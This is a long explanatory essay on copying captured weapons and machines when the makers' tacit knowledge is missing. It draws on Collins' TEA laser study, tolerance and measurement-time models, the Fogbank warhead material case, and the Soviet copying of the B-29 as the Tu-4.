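# Copying captured hardware when the makers' know-how is missing

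## What is tacit knowledge, and how can an object carry it?

Reverse engineering means examining a thing to work out how it is built or how it works. Governments have used it for weapons that their own engineers could not design, or not soon enough. They obtained an aircraft or a missile, took it apart and tried to manufacture their own. The best-documented case is the Tu-4, a heavy bomber that the Soviet Union copied in the 1940s from American B-29s that had come down on its territory. Other attempts varied considerably in what the copiers managed to make and how long they took.

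All these cases raise the question of what someone can learn from a machine without access to the people who made it. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. A thief who copies the file has an exact duplicate without needing a factory, but may not have the developers' knowledge.

Around 1970, several physics laboratories tried to build a new kind of laser from written descriptions. The equipment cost at most two thousand pounds, but the sociologist Harry Collins spoke to nobody who had succeeded using the written descriptions alone. Soviet industry, by contrast, had specimens of the B-29 to work from and produced a bomber. The comparison is unfair because a state can spend far more on a bomber than a physics department can on a laser, and because the early laser papers left things out. Still, it suggests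 that a finished object can supply something that papers often lack.

### Skill that people cannot put into words

The usual name for what the papers lack is tacit knowledge, an idea from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, used cycling and swimming as examples. A cyclist in some sense knows how to keep his balance, but he may have no idea how he does it, or quite the wrong idea, and still ride. Four years later, in *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi made the point in the phrase people remember him for, "we can know more than we can tell".

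Polanyi argued that people can teach these skills without being able to put them fully into words. Teaching works only so far as the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow the instructions, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered for himself something the teacher could not say. Polanyi granted that a careful study of a cyclist's movements might identify some of them. But learning them one by one would not teach someone to ride, because the learner also has to find the knack of coordinating them.

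Tacit knowledge is skill that people have and use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. Its counterpart is codified knowledge, which people have set out in drawings, manuals, papers or code. Polanyi called the opposite of tacit knowledge "explicit". He thought modern industry still relied on tacit knowledge. *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) collects the relevant passages, including one where Polanyi wrote that even cloth-making and steel production involve know-how that nobody can specify, and that the quality of the product depends on it.

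The "have not" and the "cannot" in that definition are different obstacles, because engineers could still record a detail they had never written down. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, counted both as tacit and expected much of the unrecorded part to become explicit as a science matures. Tsoukas (2002) was warier of this picture. He denied that new knowledge comes from making tacit knowledge explicit, and argued that it comes from skilled people acting together in new ways. A copier need not settle the dispute, because the detail is missing either way. A better manual could have supplied it only if engineers had been able to record it.

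### Who managed to build the laser

The laser study is the standard evidence that this matters in practice. It concerned the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser. Gas lasers give more power at higher gas pressure, but the electrical discharge that drives them then tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt. The TEA laser avoids this by using pulses too short for an arc to form, and by sending the discharge across the laser instead of along it. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running early in 1968, but the design stayed classified until the laboratory announced it at the start of 1970.

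In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were building one (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Five were university departments and two were government laboratories, one of them a defence laboratory. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Success was easy to judge, since a laser either works or does not.

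The laboratories learned to build working lasers through contact with a laboratory that already had one. Collins traced twelve main transfers of information. Four involved a person moving for some time, for example as a visiting fellow or on a student placement. The others happened through visits and telephone calls, often several rounds of them, with failed attempts in between. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser himself, and both failed.

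Papers were not enough partly because scientists kept some details secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". If secrecy were the only reason, a more honest paper would have solved the problem, and the study would show only that scientists guard their lead.

Even the successful builders did not know which features of their lasers mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (roughly, how strongly the component opposes a rapid change of current), which people at the time thought insignificant. A visitor from the original Canadian group noticed this only because of his earlier experience. One source laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A laboratory that took this advice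 could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

By 1974 someone had published a much more detailed article, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to follow it, and began by phoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances (how much a dimension can vary with the part still working) were correct. Collins did not yet know how that attempt would end.

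Collins studied only seven laboratories and chose the case as an illustration. He thought it was probably unusually favourable to his argument, because the field was so new that hardly anyone had learned its craft as a student. He did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from publications. A British defence laboratory and a French one had built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians, so good laboratories could evidently get most of the way by themselves. The study supports a narrower claim, that while a technique is young, its makers cannot write complete instructions for it, even when they want to. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi later argued something similar about nuclear weapons.

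### What a finished object supplies

Collins did not report that any laboratory learned to build the laser by taking one apart, so applying the study to captured hardware requires inference. He gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A builder who had visited a working laboratory would make a complicated metal frame to hold a big capacitor close to the top electrode. A builder who had only the circuit diagram would naturally put this heavy component on the bench. The lead up to the electrode was then too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser did not work. Both builders had followed the diagram correctly, but a circuit diagram shows connections, not distances. The second builder could have measured the right distance on a finished laser.

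The example shows that a copier can learn from an object some of what a teacher would otherwise have to explain. Its makers had to decide every length, material and position to build it, whereas a paper includes only what its writer thought worth recording. A copier who has the object also doesn't depend on what a laboratory will show or tell visitors. Some of the laser builders showed visiting scientists only part of their apparatus. Others answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, and Collins suspected an unwritten rule that visitors could remember what they saw but not photograph it. Someone who has the object can photograph all of it and go back a month later to a part that looked unimportant at first.

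How far this helps depends on what sort of knowledge is missing. In his later paper Collins separated five sorts:

- things that the expert conceals, or that a journal has no room for;
- things that go unsaid because expert and learner are attending to different variables;
- things that one has to point at or feel, since words and pictures do not convey them;
- habits that matter although nobody has noticed that they do;
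- abilities, such as speaking one's own language grammatically, that people exercise without knowing how.

A specimen helps with the first two. It may even deal with the fourth if the habit left a mark on the object, because a copier who reproduces everything will reproduce that mark without learning why it was there. It helps much less with abilities that the makers used but that left no trace on the object. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, reports Collins's view that a significant part of tacit knowledge belongs to a community and not to any one person, which makes that part even harder for a copier to get from a specimen.

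Someone who tries to copy everything must be able to see everything. One British group told Collins that they had built what was, as far as they could see, an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. Theirs did not work. They could not explain why and gave up. A copier also cannot tell from a specimen which features are essential. Someone copying a laser with finely machined electrodes would have machined them just as finely, at great expense, without suspecting that banister rail would do. People who study copying distinguish knowledge of the product from process knowledge, which is knowledge of how the makers produced its parts.

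A working object also proves that the goal is attainable. The inventors of the TEA laser went ahead despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work, but few people persist for long against such advice. A physicist told Collins that the helium-neon laser, an older type, takes so much patience to line up that nobody would believe in it without having heard that it worked: "Once you know it will go you can do it."

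News of a success can also have this effect, if people believe it. For about twenty years a team in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals, once struck, go on vibrating for an extraordinarily long time. Physicists measure this by a "quality factor", and the Russian values ran up to 400 million. Western laboratories could get no higher than about 50 million, and some doubted the Russians. In the summer of 1998 members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading, but the care with which the Russians worked convinced the Glasgow physicists, who kept trying through months of further failure because of it. In June 1999, with the Russian back in the laboratory, they passed 100 million. The Glasgow group had to trust the Russians that such values were possible, whereas someone who owns a working aircraft does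 not need to trust anyone to know that such an aircraft can fly.

The object gives the copier a standard to test against. He can compare a new part with the old one, and the copy's performance with the original's. But the object is a usable standard only if he knows, or can find out, how it performed when it was in good order. In the sapphire case, the Russian visitor had left a crystal behind in Glasgow, and the group spent three weeks trying twenty different ways of suspending it without getting a quality factor above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal had never been as good as he had said.

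### What the copier has to bring

All of this assumes somebody who can make sense of the parts. In passages that Beira quotes, Polanyi held that a physical and chemical investigation of a machine can reveal nothing about how it works. It would yield the shape and composition of every piece but miss the machine's "operational principle", the way the parts act together to serve a purpose. Reverse engineering is still possible because engineers know more than physics and chemistry. They have seen pumps and valves before, and they recognise one in an unfamiliar engine because they already know what it is for.

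Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, gave this sort of preparedness its name. They defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows in related fields. Firms acquire it as a by-product of their own research and manufacturing, or directly, by sending staff for technical training. Their evidence includes an experiment in which students who already knew one programming language, Pascal, learned a second, LISP, much more effectively than students who were starting from nothing.

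They also argue that a few experts who understand the outside information are not enough if the colleagues who must act on it cannot follow them. They add that the capacity accumulates, so a firm that neglects a field early on may be unable to catch up later. Applying this to a state's arms industry is an analogy, but a reasonable one, because a design bureau may understand a captured engine perfectly and still have no factory able to make the bearings. The laser laboratories also fit the pattern, since the number of visits each one needed depended partly on its initial expertise.

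### Using, assessing and producing

When people say that a country "mastered" a captured weapon, they may mean that it learned to use the weapon, assess it or produce it. Using the weapon means getting it to do its job. Assessing it, which armed forces call technical exploitation, means examining and operating it to learn its strengths and weaknesses, without intending to copy it. Producing it means making more.

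Success at one of these is poor evidence of success at another. When Collins wrote, one British laboratory had bought a Canadian-made TEA laser because it had tried and failed to build one. It could presumably use the laser well, but it still could not make one. Manufacturers work to widen this gap, since a product that needs no special skill from its user is easier to sell. A copying programme that never delivers a working weapon may still have taught its engineers where the original is weak. Collins's laboratories needed only one or two lasers for their own use, and building those is very different from producing hundreds that all perform alike. A photograph of a foreign missile on a launcher shows that somebody has the missile, but not who made it.

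How the object changed hands also affects what came with it. A captured weapon comes from an enemy in wartime and may well be damaged. An interned weapon belongs to a country at war but has ended up in a neutral country, which keeps it. The Soviet Union acquired its B-29s this way while it was neutral in the war between the United States and Japan. A stolen object comes with whatever else the thief managed to take, possibly including documents, but its new holder can hardly ask the maker questions. A buyer often can, and may also get manuals, spare parts and training. Buyers of a manufacturing licence get even more. The Canadian laser laboratories, for example, gave their licensees engineers' drawings and continuing advice. If a country buys a weapon and soon copies it, the seller's help may explain the speed better than anything the country's engineers learned from the weapon.

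## What does taking a machine apart reveal, and what stays hidden?

Someone who has only the machine must make a set of drawings from it, then build a second machine from the drawings. Taking the machine apart reveals mostly product knowledge, meaning its shape, parts, materials and behaviour. Building a copy also requires process knowledge, such as the makers' settings, tools, tests and skills. Some of this can be inferred from traces that manufacturing often leaves, such as tool marks or the seam of a mould, but the traces need interpreting and many steps leave none.

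Reverse engineering follows much the same order for any object. Harston and Mattson's *Metrics for Evaluating the Barrier and Time to Reverse Engineer a Product* (2010) cites a four-stage scheme from a 1994 textbook: evaluate the product, document the findings, verify a prototype, and carry out the project. For a weapon, the first two stages involve a great deal of work.

### From the machine to the drawings

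If the machine still runs, the copiers run it before they open it. They record its speed, fuel consumption, temperature and response to the controls, and later judge the copy by these readings. But an operator without the manual may ruin the only example. The readings also cover only the conditions that the copiers try. A month of summer running will not show them how an engine starts in deep cold, or how many hours the makers expected between overhauls. They also learn almost nothing at this stage about how the machine was made.

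Dismantling shows what the parts are, how they fit together and what connects to what. It does not show the order of assembly, which need not be the reverse of the order of dismantling. Factories build several sub-assemblies at the same time and hold parts in position with jigs, frames that never leave the building. Sometimes they join two parts before drilling through both, so that the holes line up. A copier who finds aligned holes cannot easily tell whether the makers drilled them before or after joining the parts. Some joints also cannot be opened without destroying them, so a copier with a single specimen has to choose between seeing inside and keeping it whole.

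Next the copiers measure and weigh each part. If a part is lighter than its outline and supposed metal imply, it is hollow somewhere or made of a different metal. They then know the dimensions of one example of each part, but not how much the makers let those dimensions vary.

Copiers then analyse the materials. A laboratory can measure an alloy's composition and hardness and examine its grain under a microscope. Heat treatment is harder to work out. Two pieces of steel with the same composition can differ greatly in hardness and toughness, depending on how they were heated and cooled. A metallurgist can often recognise the general kind of treatment from the grain, but different combinations of temperature and time can produce much the same result, so finding a workable one may take trial and error. Harston and Mattson mention parts that the maker heat-treated in only one area, which a copier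 may not even suspect. Curtis, Harston and Mattson (2011), in *The fundamentals of barriers to reverse engineering*, add hidden or microscopic features and the complicated surfaces of turbine blades, which help make jet engines hard to copy. Designers can also create such obstacles deliberately. Harston (2009), in *A Methodology for Designing Product Components with Built-in Barriers to Reverse Engineering*, gave two examples in which altering a material's microstructure made a part behave in ways an imitator would not expect.

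Finally, the copiers redraw everything. Each drawing must name a material that their own industry can supply, which is why metric sheet metal gave the Soviet copiers of the B-29 so much trouble. It must also state how an inspector should check the part, which the copiers cannot learn from the finished part. They also cannot recover designs that the makers tried and abandoned. If a bracket looks heavier than necessary, they do not know whether the designer was careless or a lighter one cracked in testing, so it is safer to copy the heavy one.

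### What one shaft says about the next

A drawing gives a target size and a tolerance for each dimension, but a copier measuring a specimen learns only its actual size. If a shaft measures 19.994 mm, he will probably guess that the designer wanted 20 mm. He can't tell whether the designer allowed 0.01 mm or 0.05 mm either way, because the shaft would be acceptable under both tolerances, and a better micrometer would not help. The shaft may also have worn in use, in which case even the 20 mm is doubtful.

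More specimens help, but some are more informative than others. A single unworn shaft at 19.962 mm rules out the limit of 0.01 mm, provided that the makers kept to their own limits. Shafts that all lie close to 20 mm are weaker evidence. If the makers' shafts varied evenly across the full range allowed by a limit of 0.05 mm, only one in five would come within 0.01 mm of 20, and the chance of five in a row doing so would be 1 in 3,125. A copier with five such shafts can therefore be confident that they did not come from a factory like that. They could still have come from a factory that had a limit of 0.05 mm and much better machines than it needed. If its shafts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.004 mm, nearly 99 in 100 would lie within 0.01 mm of the target, whatever the limit was. Measuring ten of them would show the copier how good the machines were, but not what limit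 was on the drawing.

Extra specimens also let people average their measurements to better estimate the intended size, and give them practice at measuring. Curtis, Harston and Mattson (2013) set out to describe the effect of this practice in *Characterizing the Effects of Learning When Reverse Engineering Multiple Samples*.

A cautious copier will choose the tight limit and reject more parts as a result. If his grinding machine produces shafts that average 20 mm with a standard deviation of 0.015 mm, a limit of 0.05 mm means rejecting about one shaft in a thousand. With a limit of 0.01 mm, his inspectors reject about half, so he needs about two thousand attempts to make a thousand good shafts, or a better machine. If the makers allowed 0.05 mm, nearly all of those rejects would have been usable.

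Guessing too loosely is worse, because the trouble appears later. Suppose now that the real limit was 0.01 mm, and that the shaft turns in a hole which the makers bored to between 20.02 and 20.04 mm. The gap in the original machine was then always between 0.01 and 0.05 mm. A copier who has guessed 0.05 mm will accept shafts of up to 20.05 mm, and some of these will not fit their holes. If he uses the same grinding machine, and his holes vary evenly over the original range, about 3 in every 100 random pairs will jam. At that rate, a mechanism with fifty such joints has about a four in five chance of containing at least one pair that jams. Other pairs will assemble with a gap of up to 0.09 mm, and may rattle apart in service.

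When copied shafts don't all fit their holes, skilled fitters can try one after another until something fits, or file the parts. The parts are then no longer interchangeable, which matters to an air force that wants spares. The original makers may also have sorted their shafts by size and matched them to holes. A copier with only one machine can't tell whether a perfect fit came from precise machining or from sorting.

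### Estimating how long the measuring takes

Harston and Mattson tried to put numbers on this stage. They separate time from barrier, which people tend to confuse. Time is the total man-time, ignoring any saving from parallel work, and a barrier is anything that impedes the work. The keys of a computer keyboard present a low barrier because each one is simple to measure, but measuring them all may still take a long time because there are so many.

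Their model borrows the mathematics of an electrical capacitor, a component that stores charge, as it empties through a resistor. The charge flows quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Harston and Mattson observed that information comes out of a product in a similar way, with the easy dimensions coming quickly and the awkward ones slowly. They use three equations:

B = P / F²

S = K × F / P

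T = −B × S × ln(K / K₀)

B is the barrier and T is the time. F is the rate at which a person extracts information, for instance in dimensions per second. P, or "power", is the work the person does per unit of time, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the information the product still contains, and K₀ is the amount it contained at the start. S, which the paper calls the product's information storage ability, corresponds to the capacitor's capacitance. For a product with several types of information, such as geometry and materials, the total time is the sum of the times for each type.

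The formula for time simplifies. S describes the product before anyone has extracted any information, so K in the second equation takes its starting value, K₀. Multiplying B by S then gives K₀/F, and P cancels, as Harston and Mattson point out. An emptying capacitor never quite reaches zero, so they count the job as finished when 5% of the information remains. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the predicted time is about three times the number of dimensions divided by the rate of measuring.

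To find F, the researchers let a person get familiar with a dimension, timed him measuring it, and repeated this for other dimensions. They then asked four people to record the dimensions of two machine parts in enough detail for somebody to recreate the parts. Part 127 was fairly simple, and they chose Part 128 because it was near the limit of what the model could handle. Times are in seconds.

| Person | Part 127, actual | Part 127, predicted | Error | Part 128, actual | Part 128, predicted | Error |
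|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,020 | 3,579 | −11% | 629 | 845 | +34% |
| 2 | 3,473 | 2,656 | −24% | 568 | 887 | +56% |
| 3 | 1,367 | 1,433 | +5% | 595 | 656 | +10% |
| 4 | 2,201 | 2,323 | +6% | 522 | 733 | +40% |

Harston and Mattson's third test was an Apple keyboard, which they had already dismantled. The model predicted that measuring it would take 25,649 seconds, a little over seven hours, and it took 23,667. Across more than 50 data sets, they put the average error at 12.2%.

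Dividing the number of dimensions by the rate, without the factor of three, underestimated the times for the two parts by 44% to 76%. Applying the measuring tool was evidently less than half of the work. A copier must also decide what to measure and in what order, and check that nothing is missing, which the timed trials left out.

The average error makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. The published predictions imply that the count of dimensions for Part 127 ran from about 30 for the fastest person to nearly 70 for the slowest, although all four had the same part. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from having the right count for each person, and a designer who wants to predict how soon a rival will catch up does not have that count. Harston and Mattson acknowledge a version of this difficulty. The designer knows how much relevant information the product contains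 but has to guess how fast a competitor works, while the competitor knows his own speed but has to guess how much there is to find. The competitor may also be unable to tell relevant information from superfluous information, a problem that also arose with Collins's finely machined electrodes.

The barrier, B, is the less useful of the two numbers. Harston and Mattson set P at 1 in all these tests, so B depended only on the person's speed. Person 1's barrier was 307.8 for both parts, or one dimension every 17.5 seconds, and the keyboard's barrier was also 307.8. B therefore describes how hard a certain kind of measurement is for a certain person, and does not distinguish a bracket from a keyboard.

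For weapons, the larger limitation is that all three tests covered only geometry. Nobody analysed the keyboard's materials or electronics. The equations also cover only the extraction of information, and Harston and Mattson treat the time needed to manufacture the copy as a separate subject.

### Building the copy and testing it

Gaps in the drawings become apparent when a factory tries to use them. A casting comes out with bubbles, or a part that measured correctly warps after hardening. The copier can't tell from the captured machine what share of such failures is normal, because it contains only parts the makers accepted. If the original makers routinely scrapped a third of their castings, a copier who scraps a third may conclude that he has misunderstood something and spend months looking for the mistake.

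The makers usually have such things on paper, but someone can have the weapon without having the papers. From 1952 to 1989, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores still in American nuclear weapons. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, its staff documented everything, but when the plant shut, the papers went into boxes in a vault and people nearly forgot about them.

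Testing the copy against the original catches only some errors. If a copied engine gives the same power as the original on the same fuel, that is good evidence that the copier has the main things right, but poor evidence of how long the copy will last, since a part with the wrong heat treatment may run perfectly for fifty hours and break in the sixtieth. The copier also has to decide what the machine must withstand. He can try to match the original in every respect, which is expensive, or relax some requirements and hope they were unimportant.

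Even the owners of a design can misjudge what it requires. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, refurbished the B61 bomb. NNSA had planned to reuse a certain plastic, but tests showed that it did not work properly under some conditions. Trying to develop a substitute added $11 million to the cost, and NNSA could not make one that kept its shape. The test conditions came from 1960s requirements, and it turned out that the armed forces no longer needed the critical one. NNSA then returned to the old plastic, which it no longer manufactured, and took it out of decommissioned bombs. It had worked to an outdated requirement for several years despite having the written specification, which a foreign copier would have lacked.

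### Fogbank

The same audit covers a better-known case, in which makers struggled to repeat their own work. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for the US Navy's submarine missiles. When NNSA started a programme in 2000 to extend the warheads' life, it needed to make more Fogbank. According to GAO, the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. The production buildings at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee were also gone, apart from a pilot plant that made small quantities for tests. NNSA still had Fogbank inside the old warheads.

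NNSA ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and estimated that two years would be enough to test and perfect the process there. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong. The new plant opened about a year late, which left half the planned time to relearn the process. Work at the pilot plant had stopped after 2003 for lack of money and resumed in 2004. Staff there found that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, but they did less of this work than NNSA had planned.

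In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and factories, but the first refurbished warhead was not ready until September 2008, a year late. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop an alternative material, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas and its technicians on standby. The $92 million figure sometimes cited counts the $23 million twice.

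Los Alamos explained the failure in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The new team had run into production failures much like those the original scientists had noted, and traced them to an impurity. The old purification method had left some of the impurity in the material, subtly changing its structure in a way that a later production step depended on. Nobody had documented this, tested for it or controlled it. The new purification method removed more of the impurity, and the product got worse. Once the team understood this, they worked out the right concentration, added the impurity in a separate step, and monitored it.

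The original makers had not concealed the impurity's importance. They did not know about it, so they could not have written it down. It belongs with the habits in Collins's list that matter without anyone having noticed. Full records might still have saved NNSA if its staff had followed the old purification exactly and so kept the impurity without understanding why. An outsider with a sample might conceivably have found the impurity too, if enough of it survived in the finished material, but would have had good reason to dismiss it as contamination.

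People disagree about how much of the delay to blame on lost knowledge. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported in 2009 that engineers at Oak Ridge, where Y-12 stands, had repeatedly failed over several years to duplicate the material, but an NNSA spokesman denied that the department had lost crucial skills. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favours nuclear reductions, concluded from the GAO report that poor planning and incompetent management mattered at least as much. GAO's own conclusions lean that way. It noted that the plant's delay in opening almost exactly matched the programme's delay, and thought that better risk management might have avoided or reduced the trouble. Still, the late opening did so much damage because NNSA needed those two years to relearn something it had once done routinely. According to the Center,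 NNSA said that successful production had resumed by spring 2008.

NNSA also had an unusually strong reason to reproduce the material exactly. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, so nobody could test a warhead with a substitute inside by setting it off. The computer models available in 2000 were not good enough to establish conclusively that another material would work the same way, and the Navy preferred Fogbank because it had a record from real tests. Most copiers of weapons can fire the missile or fly the aircraft and change whatever fails.

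## How did the Soviet Union copy the B-29 bomber?

The Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 could fly the original, fly their copy and compare the two. They began with three flyable B-29s and the wreck of a fourth, so they could take one apart and still keep another intact. But Soviet industry had never produced such an aircraft.

The B-29 Superfortress was the heaviest bomber yet built. Its crew sat in pressurised compartments, and its gunners aimed the turrets by remote control. *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), an Air & Space Forces Magazine article by retired US Air Force colonel Walter Boyne, puts the cost of the American programme at about $3 billion. That is more than the United States spent developing the atomic bomb.

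In 1940 the Soviet Union had the world's largest force of four-engined bombers, according to *Tu-4 BULL*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists. After the German invasion, its factories concentrated on fighters and ground-attack aircraft. By spring 1945 the air force had as many as 15,000 operational aircraft, but only about 32 serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated and unreliable type.

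### Three bombers and a wreck

Under Lend-Lease, its wartime aid programme for friendly nations, the United States gave the Soviet Union fighters, transports and medium bombers, but no heavy bombers. According to the historian Von Hardesty in Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, the Soviets asked for heavy bombers three times. In 1943 Soviet officials slipped the B-29 into a long list of other aircraft, and the Americans were amused but refused it.

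The following year B-29s began to arrive anyway. American crews were bombing Japanese targets from bases in China, and a crew in trouble might find Vladivostok, on the Soviet Pacific coast, easier to reach than their base. The first B-29 to land there was *Ramp Tramp*, on 29 July 1944 by Hardesty's account. The history website Weapons and Warfare dates the landing to 20 July and attributes the name to the long periods the aircraft spent on the ground for maintenance. In August a second crew baled out over Soviet territory, and their B-29 crashed into a hillside. Two more, the *General H. H. Arnold Special* and *Ding Hao!*, landed safely in November.

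The Soviet Union had a neutrality pact with Japan and could not risk a second war while it was fighting Germany, so it interned the bombers and their crews. The airmen spent months in camps before the Soviet secret police quietly let them cross into Iran. The Soviets kept the aircraft, and the United States made no concerted diplomatic effort to recover them, partly because it wanted good relations with Moscow. According to *Weapons and Warfare*, the Americans also thought that three bombers would add little to Soviet strength and did not believe that Soviet industry could copy them.

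The bombers had landed at a naval airfield, so the Soviet navy tested them. It gave the job to Semyon Reidel, a pilot and engineer who knew English. He had the flight and maintenance manuals that the Soviets had found in one of the aircraft, and he and his technicians used a dictionary to relabel every switch in the bomber *Ramp Tramp*. He flew it to a quieter airfield on 9 January 1945. Two colleagues had two days to learn the B-29, and Reidel gave them an exam on the third.

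Test flights in the Far East continued until July. The measured performance was somewhat below the official American figures, presumably because the aircraft had seen hard use. Judging the copy by these measurements alone would have set the standard a little low, but the Soviets could check them against the manuals and American data, which a copier with only the hardware would not have had.

### Stalin's order

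Andrei Tupolev, who would direct the copying, was already designing his own long-range bomber, the Samolet 64 ("Aircraft 64"). When Stalin summoned him in the early summer of 1945, Tupolev expected to discuss that design and brought an album of colour drawings, but Stalin talked about the B-29 instead. The order to copy it came on 22 June, with a two-year deadline, and Stalin cancelled the Samolet 64 at the same time. The copy was first called the B-4, for "bomber with four engines", and later the Tu-4.

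Tupolev had reason to fear missing a deadline. The police had arrested him in 1937 on the absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to Germany, and he had worked as a prisoner in a design bureau until 1941. Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police since 1938, now supervised the bomber project for Stalin.

Stalin wanted an exact copy because, according to both Hardesty and Boyne, changing one part would mean changing others. If a factory made a pump slightly larger than the original, its bracket would no longer fit, a nearby pipe would have to move, and the factories making the bracket and the pipe would have to change their drawings too. If every factory copied its American sample, none would have to wait for the others' decisions.

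The rule also cut short arguments with suppliers. Some suppliers wanted to use their own products or methods, which were already in production and occasionally better than the American ones, but Tupolev refused. Leonid Kerber, a radio and navigation specialist at the bureau, recalled that the engineers needed a high-ranking general's permission even to use Soviet parachutes.

Much of what historians know about the project comes from Kerber, who wrote a biography of Tupolev in 1973. Soviet authorities suppressed much of it, according to HistoryNet. The book circulated in the underground press. Hardesty, who interviewed Kerber in 1991, edited the English edition. Kerber saw the work firsthand, but he was also Tupolev's friend, and his account of Tupolev's private doubts is hard to check.

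### From 105,000 parts to 40,000 drawings

Tupolev had chosen the *General H. H. Arnold Special* for dismantling, and he first inspected it on the night of 10 July 1945. *Ding Hao!* stayed on the ground as a reference, so that engineers could see how each part fitted into a complete aircraft. *Ramp Tramp* continued to fly, and the crashed B-29 supplied spare parts.

Technicians dismantled the aircraft in the only hangar at Moscow's Central Airfield that was big enough. They marked the position of pipes and wires before removing them. They broke the aircraft down into assemblies and then into single pieces, and numbered, weighed, measured, photographed and described each one. Specialists also worked out what each piece was made of, and had particular trouble with plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants.

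According to Hardesty, the bomber had about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen completed about 40,000 detailed drawings. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* gave the same numbers in 2001, when he presented his research. Some other accounts give 105,000 drawings, probably because they confuse the drawings with the parts. The Kazan factory, which was to build the first aircraft, received its drawings in April 1946, according to the website Nuclear Companion. That was nine months after Tupolev's first inspection, so if all thousand draftsmen worked throughout, each finished about one drawing a week.

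About 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes took part. Tupolev could not manage so many suppliers alone, and he did not want to plead with them for parts. He asked the deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers to have each ministry name one person, often a deputy minister, who would be responsible for its deliveries and have to explain delays and poor work to Beria. Tupolev kept control of the timetable and quality.

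His coordinator, the engineer Sklyanskiy, filled out four cards for every part on order and sent them to Tupolev, the aviation ministry, the ministry supplying the part and the factory making it. Two floors of the design bureau held booths for the main components, each showing the responsible manager's name and equipped with a telephone line to the factory. Visitors could see at a glance who was late. In the hardest periods, some workers had one day off a month.

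### Where exact copying stopped

The metal skin was the first problem. Hardesty gives the standard thickness on the B-29 as 1/16 of an inch, or 1.5875 mm, and Soviet mills could not roll sheet to that thickness. Sheet 1.8 mm thick would have been about 13% heavier, reducing the aircraft's range. Sheet 1.5 mm thick would have been over 5% lighter, but weaker. The engineers therefore had to work out how strong each part needed to be and choose a Soviet thickness for it.

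The Soviet engineers used skin between 0.8 and 1.8 mm thick, which made the structure stronger in some places. (The lower figure is half of 1/16 inch, so the American skin probably varied as well.) The Tu-4 came out about one per cent heavier than the B-29. Keeping the weight so close took design work, because the engineers had to understand what a part did before they could safely change it. Hardesty writes that Tupolev decided early on not to convert American measurements to metric, but Boyne writes that every drawing was converted.

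Tupolev accepted a Soviet engine for the Tu-4, the 2,300-horsepower ASh-73TK, instead of copying the B-29's 2,200-horsepower Wright R-3350. Soviet industry had built Wright engines under licence for years, and Arkadiy Shvetsov's bureau had developed larger engines from them, including the ASh-73TK. Hardesty describes its parent design as a clone of a Wright engine, but Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, an article from Canada's national science museums, describes the Tu-4's engine as a Soviet design with cylinders like those of an American engine made under licence. The second description is closer, because the ASh-73 and the R-3350 were separate designs with a common ancestor. The ASh-73's turbochargers, which compress the air so that an engine keeps its power at height, were direct copies.

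Stalin also agreed to replace the American machine guns with Soviet 23 mm cannon. The engineers then had to redesign the gun turrets around the new weapon, which shows why he had been reluctant to allow any changes. They replaced the radio with a later American set that they knew from Lend-Lease B-25 bombers. The American equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was useless to the Soviet air force, so they fitted their own.

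The remote-controlled guns had looked much harder to copy than the engine. The pressurised cabin could not have large openings for guns, so gunners sat at sights behind transparent domes and moved the distant turrets through electrical links. Analogue computers corrected the aim for factors such as the aircraft's speed and the fall of the bullets. A gunner could also take over a turret normally controlled by someone else. Boyne considered this system in many ways the biggest challenge of the project, since it needed switches and other intricate parts unknown to Soviet industry. I. I. Toropov's team nevertheless reproduced it, to Tupolev's amazement. It probably helped that a patient engineer could trace the circuits from one component to the next.

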